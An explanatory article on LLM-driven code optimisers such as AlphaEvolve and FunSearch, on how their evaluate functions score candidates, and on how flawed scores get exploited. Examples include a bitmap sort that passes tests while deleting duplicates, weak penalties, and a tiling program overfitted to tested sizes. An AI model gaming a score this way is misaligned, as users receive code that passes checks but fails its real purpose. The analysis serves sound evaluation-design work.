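# How automated scoring shapes what LLM code optimisers learn

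## The search loop and the evaluator's place in it

A large language model (LLM) code optimiser improves a program by repeated trial. The LLM proposes a changed version of the program, scoring code called the evaluator runs that version and returns a number, and the LLM bases its next proposals on the versions that scored well. Researchers have used such systems to look for mathematical constructions, faster code for graphics chips (GPUs), better entries for programming contests and better AI agents. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of such a system: a task with an executable evaluator, an archive of earlier programs, one or more LLMs that write changes, and a search procedure that picks which programs feed the next round. The person who wants the better program usually writes the evaluator and uses existing software for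 the rest.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a programmer needs a sort routine in plain Python and starts from insertion sort, which is correct and slow. The problem description forbids calls to Python's built-in `sorted`. The programmer gives the optimiser this file:

```python
import random, time

# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def my_sort(a):
    for i in range(1, len(a)):
        j = i
        while j > 0 and a[j - 1] > a[j]:
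            a[j - 1], a[j] = a[j], a[j - 1]
            j -= 1
    return a
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def evaluate():
    total = 0.0
    for _ in range(200):
        data = random.sample(range(10_000), 1_000)
        copy = list(data)
        start = time.perf_counter()
        result = my_sort(copy)
        total += time.perf_counter() - start
        if result != sorted(data):
            return {"score": float("-inf")}
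    return {"score": -1000 * total / 200}
```

The two marker comments come from AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind optimiser that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The optimiser may change only the code between them. The rest is fixed, including `evaluate`, which times `my_sort` on 200 random lists and compares each result with a trusted sort. A candidate that sorts any list incorrectly fails. Otherwise, its score is the average time in milliseconds, negated because these systems maximise the score. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, whose worked example is also a sorting campaign, tells users to negate latency in the same way.

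Each turn begins with a controller, which is ordinary code, building the prompt. It draws a few programs from the archive and adds them, with their scores, to the program to improve and some instructions. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, typically uses just two earlier programs (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). It orders them from worse to better, labels them v0 and v1, and leaves an empty function v2 for the model to complete. On the first turn of the sorting run, the archive holds only insertion sort, with a score of, say, −30.

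The LLM replies with an edit. In AlphaEvolve, this is normally a block giving the exact lines to find and their replacements, though for a function this short a full rewrite works as well. Suppose the model writes a merge sort, which the controller inserts into the file. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, then also checks that the code the LLM may not change is still intact, and requests another proposal if it isn't (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, *ShinkaEvolve*, 2025).

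The evaluator then runs the merge sort, which passes all 200 comparisons at an average of 2 milliseconds and scores −2. When evaluation takes a lot of time or compute, AlphaEvolve can test candidates in stages of increasing difficulty and drop the weak ones early. Several of the systems also return text with the score, such as an error message, and include that text in the next prompt.

Search systems differ in how they use the evaluator's result, and some do more than accept or reject a program. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run out of time or give invalid output, and stores all the others, including mediocre ones. The score then determines how often a stored program appears in later prompts. ShinkaEvolve offers a similar rule, which ranks programs from best (rank 1) downwards and picks a parent with probability proportional to rank^(−α). With three programs and α = 1, the best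 is picked about 55% of the time and the worst 18%. At α = 0 all three are equally likely, and as α grows the rule approaches pure hill-climbing, where only the best program is chosen as a parent.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that mainly evolves prompts and adds a new candidate to its pool only if the candidate outscores its parent on a small batch of tasks. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for machine-learning engineering that records every attempt in a tree and usually works next on the best one that runs. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, as *SpecBench* (2026) describes it, follows a single chain and keeps the best candidate so far.

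Finally, the controller stores the merge sort with its score and a link to its parent, and the next turn starts. FunSearch and several later systems split the archive into "islands" that evolve separately, so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of its islands and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island. Even so, most edits do not contribute to the winning program. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four frameworks, and traced each winning program back to its start. The median path was six edits long on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems.

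The written problem description can influence what the LLM proposes, but it affects which proposals survive only if the user has turned its requirements into code that affects the score. This is why the evaluator is important. In the sorting file, for example, the description bans `sorted`, but `evaluate` does nothing to enforce the ban.

### Notation

We write x for a candidate program and f(x) for its proxy score, the number that `evaluate` returns. The real objective, u(x), is what the user wants improved, which here is the program's speed and correctness on the lists the programmer will need to sort. Usually nobody can compute u directly, so careful users keep a held-out score, h(x), measured on tests that the optimiser never sees. For the sorting task, those tests might use a few thousand lists from the programmer's logs. (The AlphaEvolve and AIDE papers use h for the evaluator itself,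 which is f here.)

Lange and colleagues worked this way on contest problems, with the public test set as f during the search and the private one for the final submission. If x₀ is the starting program and f and h are on the same scale, the measurable proxy gap is

[f(x) − f(x₀)] − [h(x) − h(x₀)],

the part of the gain that fails to show up on the hidden tests. A gap of zero is good news only as far as h itself resembles u.

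### From genetic programming to a cloud service

Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, is decades older than LLMs. Its weak point was that someone had to define the permitted mutations for each problem, and defining good ones required some knowledge of what a solution might look like. An LLM trained on a large amount of human code can generate plausible changes without such a list. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit earlier work on code for simulated robots with first showing that an LLM and an automatic scorer could form a self-improvement loop.

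FunSearch applied that loop to open problems in mathematics in 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points in an n-dimensional grid with three values per coordinate, no three of them in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. The language model was frozen, and the results took on the order of a million samples. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that one related construction took 2,000,000 programs and $800 to $1,400 of cloud computing.

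AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| LLM samples | millions | thousands |
| Evaluation time | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
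| Metrics | one | several at once |
| Prompt | earlier solutions only | long context and feedback |
| Choice of model | small; larger ones gave no benefit | stronger models help |

The drop in samples is real, but it may not mean a similar drop in computing, because a sample counts only a call to the LLM and not the computing that the call sets off. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for a construction, rather than programs that output one. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, in which it could try millions of constructions. They also found that stronger models tend to make better suggestions, though an easy problem may not need them. On one simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but running the cheap model many times was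 still the least expensive way to beat the published bound. On a harder problem, about sets of points over finite fields, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

Open systems use the same design. OpenEvolve reimplements AlphaEvolve, and *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) notes that its pool of evaluators is essentially a function the user must write. ShinkaEvolve aimed to reduce the number of samples needed. Using 150 samples, it beat AlphaEvolve's result on packing 26 circles into a square. GEPA applies the loop to prompts. AIDE is often grouped with these successors, but Jiang and colleagues released it in April 2024, before AlphaEvolve. One of the newest designs, *AgenticEvolve* (2026), replaces the single LLM request with a persistent agent that runs its own experiments between formal evaluations.

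In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers. As InfoQ reported in *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, Google's service generates the candidates, while the customer's evaluator runs on the customer's own machines and sends back scores. According to Google Cloud, the default model changed three times between the end of June and the end of October 2026. A customer's `evaluate` function stays the same until the customer rewrites it, so a scoring flaw that a weaker model never found may be exposed to a much stronger one a few months later.

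### What "learning" can mean

When people say that such a system learns, they can mean any of four things. *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to tell them apart, by where the system retains the reward.

Learning is most commonly stored in the archive. After the merge sort enters the archive, later prompts contain it and later proposals build on it. The LLM itself does not change, so deleting the archive erases the learning. Even while the archive exists, it retains learning imperfectly. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines that LLMs added during search were byte-for-byte copies of lines that the same run had earlier deleted.

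A system can also change its prompts. GEPA gives an LLM a record of what a program did, including scores and error messages, and has it rewrite the instructions. AlphaEvolve can evolve its own prompts in a separate database. In the sorting run, a new instruction might be "use insertion sort on runs shorter than 16 elements".

The third place is the agent's own code, or harness, which consists of the tools, memory and control logic around the model. A harness change might give the sorting optimiser a profiler, or a rule for restarting a stalled search. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is an agent that rewrites its own code while its model stays frozen.

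Finally, some systems also update the model's weights. *PACEvolve++* (2026) explains that ThetaEvolve trains the LLM that writes the mutations against the changing program database. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which runs reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the single problem it is trying to solve, with 25,600 attempts per problem in its reported configuration. After this kind of training, the model is more likely to write a certain kind of sorting algorithm even when nothing in the prompt suggests it.

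Whether weights are the best place to store what the search learns is an open question. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) kept the weights fixed and distilled the search into written lessons. This beat weight training in every setting the study tried, across three models and five mathematical tasks. Ma and colleagues found that training did better than accumulated context at an equal number of attempts. Both results can be true, because Ma and colleagues trained a separate model that writes harnesses and left the model that solves the problem unchanged.

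A rising score curve does not show whether any of this has happened. If the evaluator is fixed and the system always keeps its best candidate, the best score can never fall, even if later proposals are no better than early ones. Ma and colleagues make this point about their own system. All four kinds of learning also depend on the same score. If f rewards the wrong thing, the system stores the wrong lesson in its archive, prompt, harness or weights just as it would store a good one.

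### Goodhart's law and hackable scores

The general worry is that a measure of what people care about tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises hard for the measure. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned part of this into a definition. Theirs concerns the policies of a reinforcement learner and the rewards they can expect, but it carries over to programs. A proxy f is hackable with respect to u, over some set of candidates, if the set contains two candidates x and x′ such that

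f(x) < f(x′) and u(x) > u(x′).

So there is at least one swap that the score counts as progress and the user would count as a loss.

The sorting evaluator fails this test. Python's `random.sample` draws without replacement, so none of the 200 test lists contains the same number twice. Suppose the LLM proposes a bitmap sort, which keeps 10,000 flags, sets the flag for each number in the list, then reads off the set flags in order. It passes every comparison and takes, say, half a millisecond, so f rises from −2 to −0.5 and the bitmap sort replaces the merge sort as incumbent. But if a list has two equal entries, the new program returns only one of them, so the programmer now has a sort that silently deletes data.

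*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems and separates gaming a score from breaking a constraint that the designers took for granted. The bitmap sort games the score, while a candidate that called `sorted` despite the ban would break a constraint.

A small example from Skalse and colleagues shows how demanding the definition is. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe. Leaving something out is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when by looking. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, no proxy is safe unless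 it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. For finite sets of policies, safe and non-trivial proxies always exist. Programs up to a given length form a finite set, so the theorem about randomised policies does not directly apply to code optimisers. But the existence of some safe f does not mean that the one in the programmer's file is safe.

A later definition is less demanding. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the version by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), which starts from a proxy that correlates with the real reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less real reward than the reference policy. For a code optimiser, the natural reference is the starting program, so the proxy is hackable only if the top-scoring candidate is worse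 than that program. This is probably closer to what most users fear. But the definition would not count it as hacking if a run found an excellent program and then replaced it with a worse one that was still better than the original insertion sort.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and they warn that a hackable proxy is far from a guarantee of hacking. Hacking occurs only if the search reaches the bad swap. If no model proposes a bitmap sort, or the budget runs out at merge sort, the flaw in `evaluate` remains but the programmer still gets a good program.

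## The parts of an evaluate function

Most evaluators check first that the candidate runs, then that its output is valid, and finally how good that output is. The sorting evaluator does all this in a few lines.

### Three tiers

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* calls these steps validation, verification and evaluation. Validation covers whether the code compiles and whether it should run, since a company may have security or licensing rules. A check for the forbidden `sorted` would belong here. If validation fails, Google recommends returning a very low number such as −10,000, and AlphaEvolve then ignores the program. The number has to be lower than anything a working program could score. If the score is negated latency in milliseconds, a correct program that takes 12 seconds gets −12,000, which is lower than the score for failing validation.

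Verification runs unit tests and checks constraints. Evaluation then measures speed, cost, accuracy or whatever else the user wants to improve. It makes sense to verify first because the speed of a program that gives wrong answers usually doesn't matter.

*RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that search for unusual arrangements of points, follows this sequence carefully. Its evaluator checks that each returned arrangement has the right shape and consists of finite whole numbers with no point repeated, then computes the score from the points themselves. A program may return up to 32 arrangements but receives the score of the single best one, so it can't combine a good value on one measure from one arrangement with a good value on another measure from a different one.

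Some evaluators return text along with the score used to choose which programs to keep. The text helps the LLM write a better edit, because programs with similar accuracy may fail for very different reasons. For example, *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, and adds a few concrete failures to the next prompt.

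### A circle-packing evaluator, line by line

Packing circles into a square is a common first exercise for these systems, and the scoring code is short enough to read in full. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, describes a version with circles of equal size, where the aim is to make their common radius as large as possible. The candidate proposes only the centres. In Python, the evaluator could look like this:

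```python
import math
from itertools import combinations

def evaluate(propose_centres, n=26):
    try:
        centres = [(float(x), float(y)) for x, y in propose_centres(n)]
    except Exception as error:
        return {"score": -math.inf, "insight": f"bad output: {error}"}
    if len(centres) != n:
        return {"score": -math.inf, "insight": f"need {n} centres"}
    if not all(0 <= x <= 1 and 0 <= y <= 1 for x, y in centres):
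        return {"score": -math.inf, "insight": "centre outside square"}
    wall = min(min(x, 1 - x, y, 1 - y) for x, y in centres)
    gap = min(math.dist(p, q) for p, q in combinations(centres, 2))
    return {"score": min(wall, gap / 2)}
```

The `try` block runs the candidate and converts its output into pairs of numbers. If the program crashes or its output can't be converted, the function returns a score of minus infinity and the error message. The next check rejects a wrong number of centres, because leaving out a circle would make room for larger ones. The third check requires every centre to lie in the square. It also rejects "not a number" values, because they fail every such comparison.

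The last three lines measure quality. `wall` is the shortest distance from any centre to a side of the square, and `gap` is the shortest distance between two centres. Circles of radius r stay inside the square if r is at most `wall`, and they do not overlap if r is at most half of `gap`. The score is the smaller of these two limits, which is the largest radius that fits. With four circles centred at (0.25, 0.25), (0.75, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.75), both limits are 0.25. If the first centre moves to (0.35, 0.25), `gap` shrinks to 0.4 and the score falls to 0.2.

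In this design, the candidate does not specify a radius, so it cannot produce overlapping circles, and the evaluator needs no rule against them. However, the score depends only on the tightest spot, so improving the layout elsewhere in the square does not change it.

Google's introductory tutorial for AlphaEvolve packs 26 circles, which may differ in size, into a square. The score is the sum of their radii, so enlarging any circle raises it. The candidate also returns the radii, so the evaluator must check that no circles overlap or extend outside the square. If any do, it returns a score of minus infinity and an explanation for the next prompt.

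*OpenEvolve* (2025), the article that introduced the open-source system, reports a run on the same problem. The sum of radii was about 1.87 for the starting rings of circles, 2.18 by generation 10, 2.32 for a grid at generation 100, and 2.634 at the end. The last increase came after the user changed the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques. The winning program uses a standard numerical solver with "no overlaps" and "stay in the square" as constraints, so it contains its own copy of the evaluator's rules. Such solvers meet constraints only up to a small numerical error, so the evaluator's tolerance for these errors matters.

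### Rejection or penalty

An evaluator can reject an invalid candidate or subtract a penalty from its score. Rejection is simpler because it requires no penalty weight and an invalid candidate cannot win. Georgiev and colleagues used rejection in a problem about fitting n squares into a larger one to maximise the sum of their side lengths, scoring any overlap as minus infinity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known arrangements for seven values of n, up to 50, but missed them for some larger ones. Valid arrangements are easy to find in this problem because small enough squares always fit, so the search has a starting point.

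In other problems, changing one character can take a program from the best score to the worst. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) points out that hard correctness constraints help to make the relation between programs and scores irregular and discontinuous. If nearly every candidate is invalid, rejection gives all the invalid ones the same score, so the search has no basis for choosing which of them to build on.

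A penalty avoids this, but someone has to set its weight. The usual form is

f = Score − w × Penalty.

Suppose a program plans deliveries and Penalty counts the late ones. A new candidate gains 40 points of Score by making two deliveries late.

| w | Gain in Score | Cost of two late deliveries | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 25 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

At w = 10, the late deliveries raise the candidate's score, so the search will keep it. They lower the score only when w is above 20, the gain per violation. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists this as a known risk. It recommends a much larger weight and, if that fails, a sentence in the problem description saying that such solutions are invalid whatever their score. That sentence may change what the LLM proposes, but it doesn't change how the evaluate function scores candidates.

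The threshold of 20 is right only for this candidate. A later one might gain 100 points from a single late delivery, and then w = 25 would be far too low. A fixed weight is safe only if Score has a limited range and the penalty for one violation is larger than that range.

Georgiev and colleagues built such a score for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The task is to find a large set A of whole numbers from 1 to N such that ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1 for every a and b in A. Their score was |A|/N minus the number of pairs that break this rule. Since |A|/N is never more than 1 and each such pair lowers the score by 1, any set with a positive score is valid. An invalid set with three such pairs still scores higher than a set of the same size with thirty, so the search can improve an invalid set one pair at a time.

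Real penalties are often much weaker than this. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* scores a program by its accuracy minus 0.1 times a measure of complexity and 0.1 times a measure of memorisation, such as overlap between the code and the given examples. If the memorisation measure runs from 0 to 1, a program that just stores the examples loses at most 0.1 for memorisation, which an accuracy gain of more than ten percentage points would outweigh.

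### Partial credit

The case for partial credit is similar to the case for penalties. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving 0.8 to a program that passes four of five tests, because it is closer to correct than one that passes none. It also recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints.

Giving too little credit also does harm. *JET* (2026), which evolves programs for AI agents and uses an LLM as judge, describes a shopping task in which the agent bought the right product in the right colour and at the right price, but in the wrong size. A judge with a fixed rubric predicted a reward of 0.32 and wrongly listed the price as a fault along with the size. An improved judge predicted 0.83 and listed only the size. The lower estimate might lead the search to discard a nearly finished program, and the false criticism could lead the next edit to change something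 that already worked.

Bérczi found partial credit essential for a problem about reconstructing graphs, which are networks of nodes and links. The evaluator gives the candidate every graph that can be made by deleting one node from the original, and the candidate must reconstruct the original. Exact matches were too rare at first to guide the search, so Bérczi added smaller terms for matching the total number of links and the number at each node. After about two days, AlphaEvolve had a program that reconstructed all 1,420 test graphs in one family.

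Bérczi kept the main term dominant, so that no gain on the small terms could make up for a loss on the main one. With 20 nodes there are 20 partial graphs, and matching one more of them raises the main term by 1/20. If the weights add up to 1, the main weight must be above 20/21, or about 95%, for that single step to always outweigh any combined gain on the other terms.

Partial credit can let an invalid program win. Suppose the sorting evaluator gives 100 points times the fraction of lists sorted correctly, minus the average time in milliseconds, and suppose one list in five now contains a repeated number. The original insertion sort is correct and takes 30 milliseconds, so it scores 70. The bitmap sort, which loses repeated numbers, scores 80 − 0.5 = 79.5 and replaces it. If the run stops before the LLM proposes a merge sort, which would score 98, the user receives the bitmap sort.

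The bitmap sort still deserves some credit, because the LLM can turn it into a correct and fast counting sort by replacing its yes-or-no flags with counters. An evaluator that rejects it outright may lose that idea.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells users to keep correctness as a hard gate, outside the reward, and calls this "the primary defense against the agent gaming your metric". That is hard to follow alongside Google's other advice to use soft penalties for hard constraints.

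Scoring valid and invalid programs in separate bands can reconcile the two. In the sorting example, a program that fails on any list could score −10,000 plus 1,000 times the fraction of lists it sorts correctly, while a fully correct program scores its negated time as before. The bitmap sort then gets −9,200 and insertion sort gets −30. The scores still rank incorrect programs against one another, but every correct program that takes less than nine seconds scores higher than all of them.

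Bérczi used a tiered score of this kind in work on Latin squares, which are grids where every symbol appears once in each row and column. Candidates were rules that turn one square into another, and applying a rule twice had to give back the original. Rules that failed this test got a very low score. The rest were ranked by one main measure, and the other measures mostly broke ties.

Bands determine which program wins, but invalid programs may still fill the archive and take up space in prompts. A high partial score can also be impossible to improve. Georgiev and colleagues looked for sets of 2^(k−2) + 1 points that contain no convex k-sided polygon, and scored each set by how many such polygons it had. AlphaEvolve reduced the number to one for every k up to 8, but never to zero. For k = 4, 5 and 6, mathematicians had already proved that every set of this size contains at least one.

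### Continuous or discrete scores

The clearest example of a score that helped the search comes from the geometry problem of arranging seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. Mathematicians had already proved that this is possible, and Georgiev and colleagues wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could find such an arrangement.

The obvious score, the number of touching pairs (or minus infinity if any cylinders overlap), gives no credit for moving a pair closer together unless they touch. Two such cylinders touch only when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so an edit that moves a pair's axes from 5 apart to 2.001 apart doesn't raise the score.

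Georgiev and colleagues instead minimised a loss, the sum over all pairs of (2 − d)², where d is the distance between the two axes. A pair at distance 5 adds 9 to the loss, a pair at 2.1 adds 0.01, and a pair at 2.001 adds 0.000001, so each step towards contact lowers the loss. They report that this made the optimisation faster and more successful.

With seven cylinders, the loss fell to around 10^−23 in two hours, leaving a typical pair about 10^−12 away from touching. The earlier team needed about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another. The comparison is loose because that team also proved that its arrangements were exact, while a tiny loss is only a good starting point for a proof.

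With eight cylinders, the loss stuck at 0.003, an error of roughly 0.01 per pair. The positions of n cylinders give 4n − 6 free numbers, and requiring every pair to touch imposes n(n − 1)/2 conditions. Seven cylinders have 22 free numbers and 21 conditions, but eight have 26 free numbers and 28 conditions, so there is reason to expect a failure. The result suggests, but does not prove, that eight cylinders cannot all touch.

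The successful score also gives partial credit. Cylinders whose axes are 1.9 apart overlap, and the counting score would have rejected them, but their loss is the same as at a distance of 2.1. The search could therefore pass through impossible arrangements on its way to a possible one.

An evaluate function can sometimes measure progress towards a discrete goal without giving credit for invalid results. Novikov and colleagues wanted algorithms that multiply matrices with as few multiplications as possible, an integer that rarely changes during the search. They ran each candidate from several random starting points and recorded both the lowest number it reached and the fraction of starts that reached it. A program that reaches 49 on eight starts out of ten is better than one that reaches it on only one, so the search can still improve between 49 and 48 while only algorithms that work receive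 credit.

### One metric or several

Users often care about more than one metric. Google Cloud suggests rescaling the metrics to a comparable range and starting with a weighted sum. It warns against ratios, such as accuracy divided by the product of latency and memory, because they are numerically unstable. Ratios can also favour a fast program that is usually wrong. If two programs use the same amount of memory, so that memory can be left out of the comparison, one with 90% accuracy that takes 100 milliseconds scores 0.9/100 = 0.009, while one with 10% accuracy that takes 1 millisecond scores 0.1/1 = 0.1, about eleven times as much.

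Sums have their own problem, which is that one term can swallow the others. Suppose the sorting evaluator adds three speed scores, for random lists, nearly sorted lists and reversed lists. The numbers here are invented:

| | Random | Nearly sorted | Reversed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort | 60 | 50 | 60 | 170 |
| Insertion sort | 10 | 190 | 5 | 205 |

Insertion sort is so fast on nearly sorted lists that it wins despite poor results elsewhere. If the score for nearly sorted lists has weight v, merge sort gets 120 + 50v and insertion sort gets 15 + 190v, so merge sort wins only when v is below 0.75. Google Cloud's remedy is to lower the weight of the dominant score, which may take two or three trial runs. But if a later program scores 400 on nearly sorted lists and still scores 10 and 5 on the other two, v has to be below 0.3 for merge sort to win. Capping each score at 100 is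 more robust, because insertion sort then gets at most 115, however fast it is on nearly sorted lists.

AlphaEvolve also accepts several separate scores. It keeps the best program for each metric, along with the Pareto frontier, the programs that no other program beats on one metric without losing on another. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves results even when the user cares about only one metric. They suggest this may be because programs that do well on different metrics have different structures, so the prompts contain more varied ideas.

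Google Cloud advises a limit of three to five metrics, because with more than that almost every program is best at something. If the metrics were unrelated, one program would beat another on every metric in one comparison out of eight with three metrics, but in only one out of 1,024 with ten.

Qualities such as simplicity are hard to express in code. Novikov and colleagues let an LLM grade them and add the grade to the other scores. Google Cloud's later guidance warns that raw LLM ratings are slow and noisy and quickly invite reward hacking. It proposes that an expert compare pairs of outputs and that the user fit a statistical model to the expert's choices, then use that model as a fixed scoring function.

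### Measurement, simulation and time

Some quantities can be calculated from the output, like the radius in the packing problem. Others, such as the running time of a program for graphics chips, must be measured on the actual hardware. If a direct test takes too many resources or is too noisy, Google Cloud recommends a simulation or a less demanding substitute, ideally one that gives the same candidate the same score every time. Many users guide the search with a measure that takes few resources, then confirm the winners with a more demanding one. A simulation allows many more candidates to be tested than direct measurement does, but it is further from the real objective, and the search may favour candidates that exploit whatever the simulation leaves out.

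Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, show how much the speed of a score can matter. They looked for large graphs with certain regularity properties whose nodes can be split into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best split takes time that grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so they had the candidate propose a split along with the graph, and the evaluator counted the links that crossed it. This count can never exceed the true maximum, so a poor split only makes a graph look worse than it is. Earlier graphs for these problems had at most 12 nodes, and this method found some with up to 163.

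A related problem had no such shortcut, because scoring a candidate meant solving an exponentially hard problem exactly. With the plain evaluator, the search slowed badly at 11 variables. Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to make the evaluator itself 10,000 times faster at the sizes they eventually used, 14 and 19 variables. A wrong evaluator can be very fast, so they compared each version with known answers and had a separate LLM judge its correctness. Either check alone missed wrong versions. They also rechecked the final results with the slow method, so their theorems do not depend on the fast one.

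The time needed to evaluate each candidate limits how many a search can try. Google Cloud suggests a maximum of about ten minutes. At that rate, one machine can evaluate 144 candidates a day, so 1,000 take about a week, compared with under 17 minutes at one second each. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate a candidate, but finishing that in ten minutes would require 600 machines working in parallel.

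AlphaEvolve's staged testing, known as an evaluation cascade, can save much of this time. If a full evaluation takes 600 seconds and a five-second test eliminates 80% of candidates, the average time per candidate falls to 5 + 0.2 × 600 = 125 seconds. The optimiser can then test almost five times as many programs in the same total time.

A cascade can also eliminate good programs. In the sorting task, a natural quick test would time each program on lists of ten numbers. Insertion sort tends to be faster than merge sort on lists that short, so merge sort might be eliminated before it is tested on lists of 1,000, where it is much faster. A first stage that only checks for crashes and wrong answers is safer than one that ranks programs by speed.

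Each candidate also needs its own limit, if only because some programs never finish. When the candidate is itself a search program, a short limit favours methods that make quick gains, so the limit becomes part of the task. *RadonBench* allows 1,000 calls to a fixed geometry routine instead of a set amount of time, so its limit does not depend on how busy the machine is.

### Where the effort goes

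Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took them at most a few hours on average, but many of their problems already had a number to maximise, such as the size of a set. Setup can take much longer when the user has to invent the score.

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic*, describes this in unusual detail. The paper studies a process that repairs the sharp or self-crossing points of a geometric shape step by step. To prove that the process ends, mathematicians look for a ranking function, which assigns each stage a value that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to search for one in a simplified simulation. The project took roughly eleven runs, lasting three hours to two days each, and the most time-consuming part was redesigning the scoring rules and tests rather than tuning the model.

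The first evaluator required the value to fall at every step and rejected every candidate that allowed a pause. This was too strict, because even good measures of progress can stall or rise for a while in this setting. Bérczi changed the rule so that the best value so far had to improve at least once every five steps.

The search then tended to ignore obvious progress, so Bérczi added a heavy penalty if the ranking failed to fall when the main measure of complexity fell, and a lighter penalty for the same failure on a secondary measure. The evaluator also scored each candidate on an easy part of the test set, a larger part and the whole set. Unlike a cascade, it counted all three results, giving more weight to each larger set.

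Bérczi also had to change the test set. On a broad collection of 84 cases, the best candidate from a long run solved only 14 and broke the rules 1,668 times. Bérczi narrowed the problem to one type of shape, and AlphaEvolve found functions that passed all 71 cases. GPT-5.2 Pro then found a shape outside the test set on which one of these functions failed. Bérczi added that shape and other difficult cases, bringing the test set to 100 cases.

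For this last version, Bérczi also replaced the plain count of violations with

f = 2 × (cases solved) − Σ tanh(vᵢ/10),

where vᵢ is the number of violations in case i. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so no single case can cost more than 1 point, while solving a case earns 2. Suppose one case has 3 violations and another has 100. Under a plain count, cutting the second from 100 to 90 is worth 10 points and solving the first is worth only 3. Under the new score, solving the first is worth about 2.3 points and the cut from 100 to 90 is worth almost nothing.

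The drawback is that the search gets hardly any credit for progress on a very bad case until its violations drop to about 20. This mattered less here because Bérczi started the run from the best function of the previous experiment. AlphaEvolve solved all 100 cases in about four hours.

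## What the score selects for

Bérczi's ranking function passed all 71 of its test cases but failed on a shape that was not among them. No scored case penalised that failure, so the search did not select against it. A tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows the same effect more clearly, because mathematicians know the best possible answer for every input size.

### A puzzle scored only on perfect squares

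The puzzle is to cover an n × n grid with as few non-overlapping rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. An easy pattern uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For n = 2025, the easy pattern uses 4,048 tiles and the minimum is 2,112.

Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to write a function that takes any n and returns a tiling. A tiling's score was its number of tiles plus a penalty, and lower was better. Overlapping tiles made the penalty infinite. Otherwise, the evaluator counted the uncovered squares in each row and column, took each count's difference from 1, and summed the differences to get the penalty. A single tile over the whole grid would therefore score 2n + 1, slightly worse than the easy pattern. Each program's final score was its normalised average over a wide range of grid sizes.

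The prompt required a function that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, which make up 45 of the first 2,025 whole numbers. AlphaEvolve found the minimum for every perfect square. When Georgiev and colleagues ran one of the resulting programs on all sizes, it was optimal for some non-squares and erratic on the others. The pattern that solves the squares differs slightly from the best one for every n, so a program could get a perfect score without containing the general solution.

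A prompt can still make a large difference when the score rewards what the prompt suggests. In another problem, AlphaEvolve searched for small sets of points with a certain geometric property in a finite plane of q² points. Without a hint, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. After Georgiev and colleagues told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually about the full number. Smaller sets scored better, so programs that used the hint survived. In the tiling run, by contrast, the score did not depend on the request for every n.

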